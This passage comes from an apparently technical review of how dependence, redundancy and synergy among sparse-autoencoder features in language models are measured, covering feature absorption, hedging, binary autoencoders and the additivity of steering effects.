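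The Gaussian formula uses only correlations, so it gives an O-information of zero for the exclusive-or of two fair coins, where the true value is −1 bit. It can also indicate synergy that isn't there. Clauw and colleagues describe the label as a vector with one class label per image. If the classes enter the formula as the numbers 0 to 9, no unit in the ten-digit example has a correlation above 0.52 with the label, but a weighted sum of the units gives the number exactly. The formula would then give strong synergy about the label, while exact counts give net redundancy.

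Clauw and colleagues also compared the most extreme groups in each layer. A layer of 20 units can contain a strongly synergistic group even if its units as a whole are redundant. Clauw and colleagues say their finding contradicts earlier work that found the last layers redundant, and suggest that pairwise measures missed the synergy. But Gutknecht and colleagues measured whole layers and still found redundancy, so pairwise measurement can't be the only reason for the disagreement.

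### Clusters of sparse features

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which behaviours a language model would learn from preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with one marked as better. A single behaviour can be split over many narrow sparse-autoencoder features, so they first grouped the features by statistical dependence. They recorded whether each feature fired in each sample, calculated the normalised mutual information between features, and used the top 1% of pairs to form 814 clusters.

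Clusters that were more common in the preferred responses tended to become more common in the model's own responses after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). This shows that the clusters are useful as summaries, but the features in a cluster need not be redundant. They may only share a topic, like the features for questions and software in the first section, or exclude each other, as features for formal and informal writing might. Unrelated features may also have fired once in the same sample by chance. Because a top 1% exists even among independent features, the number of clusters isn't evidence of dependence.

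Comparing the features token by token would filter out many pairs that only share a topic. The uncertainty coefficient could then separate duplicates from nested features.

### The Binary Autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained an autoencoder with a dependence penalty. The autoencoder turns a model's activations into units that are exactly 0 or 1 and rebuilds the activations from them. Training minimises both the reconstruction error and an estimate of the units' entropy over each batch of 512 inputs.

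The estimate adds up a separate entropy term for each unit, based only on how often that unit fires. It does not calculate the joint entropy, so it is too high by exactly the total correlation of the units. (The printed formula also leaves out the entropy term for a silent unit. By that formula, a fair unit would count as half a bit, so the software presumably includes both terms.)

A second penalty is meant to remove this dependence. It adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of units. This has two weaknesses:

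- The covariances in an exclusive-or triple are all zero, so the penalty ignores its 1 bit of dependence.
- Two identical units that fire on half of all inputs have a covariance of 0.25, but two that fire on 1% have a covariance of only 0.0099. The penalty is therefore weak for rare duplicates, which are the usual kind in sparse dictionaries.

Cho and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data. They built each input by tossing r independent fair coins and adding up the directions assigned to the coins that landed heads, so the true entropy was r bits. The estimates matched r for several dictionary sizes, but were clearly too high when both penalties were removed. Because the coins were independent, units that recover them have no total correlation, so the test doesn't show how accurate the estimate is when the underlying factors depend on each other. For two coins that agree in 80%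 of throws, two perfect units would give an estimate of 2 bits, while the true entropy is 1.72 bits.

In Llama 3.2-1B, the estimated entropy of the activations increased with depth and fell when the prompt contained more worked examples of a task. Cho and colleagues interpret the fall as the removal of irrelevant information. But a fall in total correlation would also lower the estimate, so the activations might contain the same amount of information with less repetition.

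The Binary Autoencoder also produced more active features than other methods. In layer 11 it had 5,464, compared with 3,417 for the best standard sparse autoencoder, but its average interpretability score was lower (0.36 against 0.44). Some of the extra features may be parts of the same property. Cho and colleagues expect the method to divide a continuous property, such as a colour value, among several binary units. When they combined four binary units into one number before decoding, the number of active features fell to 2,841.

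They also cite a large covariance among the decoder's vectors as evidence that the features are diverse and not redundant. They report the variance along the direction in which these vectors differ most. This variance grows if the vectors get longer, and it doesn't measure whether features fire together.

### Feature absorption

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trace absorption to the sparsity penalty. If a child feature occurs only when its parent does, the penalty is lower when the child's unit fires in place of the parent's than when both fire. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows.

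Suppose a parent concept is present on 5% of tokens and its child on 1%, only where the parent is also present. If the parent unit never fires on the same token as the child unit, it misses a fifth of the tokens it should detect. Yet the two units look almost independent, like the animal and dog features in the section on total correlation.

Conditioning on the parent concept reveals the problem. Let the label be 1 on the 5% of tokens where the parent concept is present.

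| Quantity, in bits | Clean parent unit | Parent unit after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Total correlation of the two units | 0.045 | 0.0006 |
| Conditional total correlation given the parent concept | 0 | 0.036 |
| Interaction information of the units and the concept | +0.045 | −0.036 |
| Information about the concept from the parent unit alone | 0.286 | 0.206 |
| Information about the concept from both units | 0.286 | 0.286 |

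With a clean parent unit, the child unit only repeats what the parent unit provides about the concept. After absorption, telling whether the concept is present requires both units, so redundancy turns into synergy. No information is lost, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal absorption either. Among tokens with the concept, exactly one of the two units fires, which produces the conditional total correlation.

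This test requires a label for the parent concept. Without one, the decoder directions can provide a clue. Chanin and colleagues show that the child unit's decoder direction comes to contain the parent's direction as well as its own, because the unit has to reconstruct both. Two units that never fire together but have similar decoder directions are therefore candidates for absorption.

### Feature hedging

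Chanin and colleagues describe a second problem, hedging, which occurs when a dictionary is too small to give every feature its own unit. A unit can then reduce reconstruction error by including part of a correlated feature that has no unit of its own. In one artificial test, the first feature was present on a quarter of inputs, and the second was present on a fifth of those and nowhere else. A sparse autoencoder with a single unit learned the first feature's direction plus about a quarter as much of the second's. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help. When the two features tended not to occur together, the unit learned a negative amount of the second's direction.

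Binary units can't reveal hedging in this test. The second feature is present only when the first is, so the mixed unit fires on exactly the same inputs as a clean unit would, and only its strength and direction are wrong. Total correlation also misses the dependence between the two features, because it measures only dependence between units and this dependence is within one.

To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2b, added 64 new units to a copy of each, and continued training both versions on the same text. If the old units had contained parts of the features that the new units took over, the old units' directions should move along those of the new units. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for 64 random directions. The remaining movement was far greater in autoencoders with at most 4,096 units than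 in larger ones, but it didn't reach zero even with 65,536 units.

It is hard to fix either absorption or hedging without worsening the other. For example, nested dictionaries, whose smaller inner parts must each reconstruct the activations alone, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Both problems can also lower the measured dependence between units. Levinson found a very low average φ among sparse features, as we would expect if the features were clean and independent, but absorption and hedging could also contribute to it.

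Artificial data can help distinguish these explanations because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark mentioned in the first section, has known correlations between its features, so one can compare the total correlation of the true features with that of the units a sparse autoencoder learned from them. In the parent and child example, the total correlation would be 0.045 bits for the true features and 0.0006 bits for the learned units. A much lower value for the learned units, as in this example, points to absorption or hedging, while a higher value suggests that the autoencoder split features or mixed them.

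### Dependence in effect

All these measures describe which units fire together, but they don't show how the units jointly affect the network's output. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether adding up the separate effects of several features predicts their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed the contributions of a random selection of them, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. They then measured a behaviour, such as the preference for the correct verb form. The choice to remove one feature was independent of the choices for the others, so the features' tendency to occur together in text did not affect the result.

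They fitted the behaviour with a sum of 16 separate effects on 256 such selections and tested the fit on 128 others. The additivity residual is the share of the behaviour's variance that the sum leaves unexplained. A second model adds one term for each pair of features. For two features A and B, the pair term is

both − A only − B only + neither

where each name stands for the size of the behaviour when only those features remain. Four simple cases show how the two quantities relate.

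| The behaviour | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Pair term | Additivity residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs either feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ⅓ |
| Needs both features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ⅓ |
| Needs exactly one feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The features are redundant in effect in the second row, since either can replace the other, and complementary in the third. The residual is the same in both rows because it uses squared errors, so one needs the sign of the pair term to distinguish the two cases.

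Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B). The features' separate effects predicted the order of the results with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pair terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the prediction in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The researchers also replaced the 16 features with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum. The features had a lower residual than the mixtures in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. Sparse autoencoders thus find components whose effects are closer to additive than those of arbitrary directions.

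The effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added features to steer a model. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features on Llama-3.1 8B and measured the response to 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. Predicting the response from each feature's separate effect left 64% of the variance unexplained and gave a rank correlation of 0.59. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78. Mueller and colleagues found almost exactly additive effects, but they steered with only two features on simple artificial sentences. The results may differ because 16 features have far more opportunities to interact.

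Two units can also be strongly dependent in the data but not in their effects, or the reverse. Suppose two units always fire together with equal strength, and each supplies half of a signal that the next layer needs. They are perfect duplicates with zero vulnerability, but removing one halves the signal, so their effects add. Now suppose two units never fire on the same input, but the next layer responds the same way to either. They share almost no information if they fire rarely, yet they would be redundant in effect if both were active.

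The safe way to delete one of the duplicates is to transfer its contribution to the other. If unit B's strength is always c times unit A's, adding c times B's decoder direction to A's and deleting B leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Identical columns of ones and zeros aren't enough, because the strengths must also be proportional.
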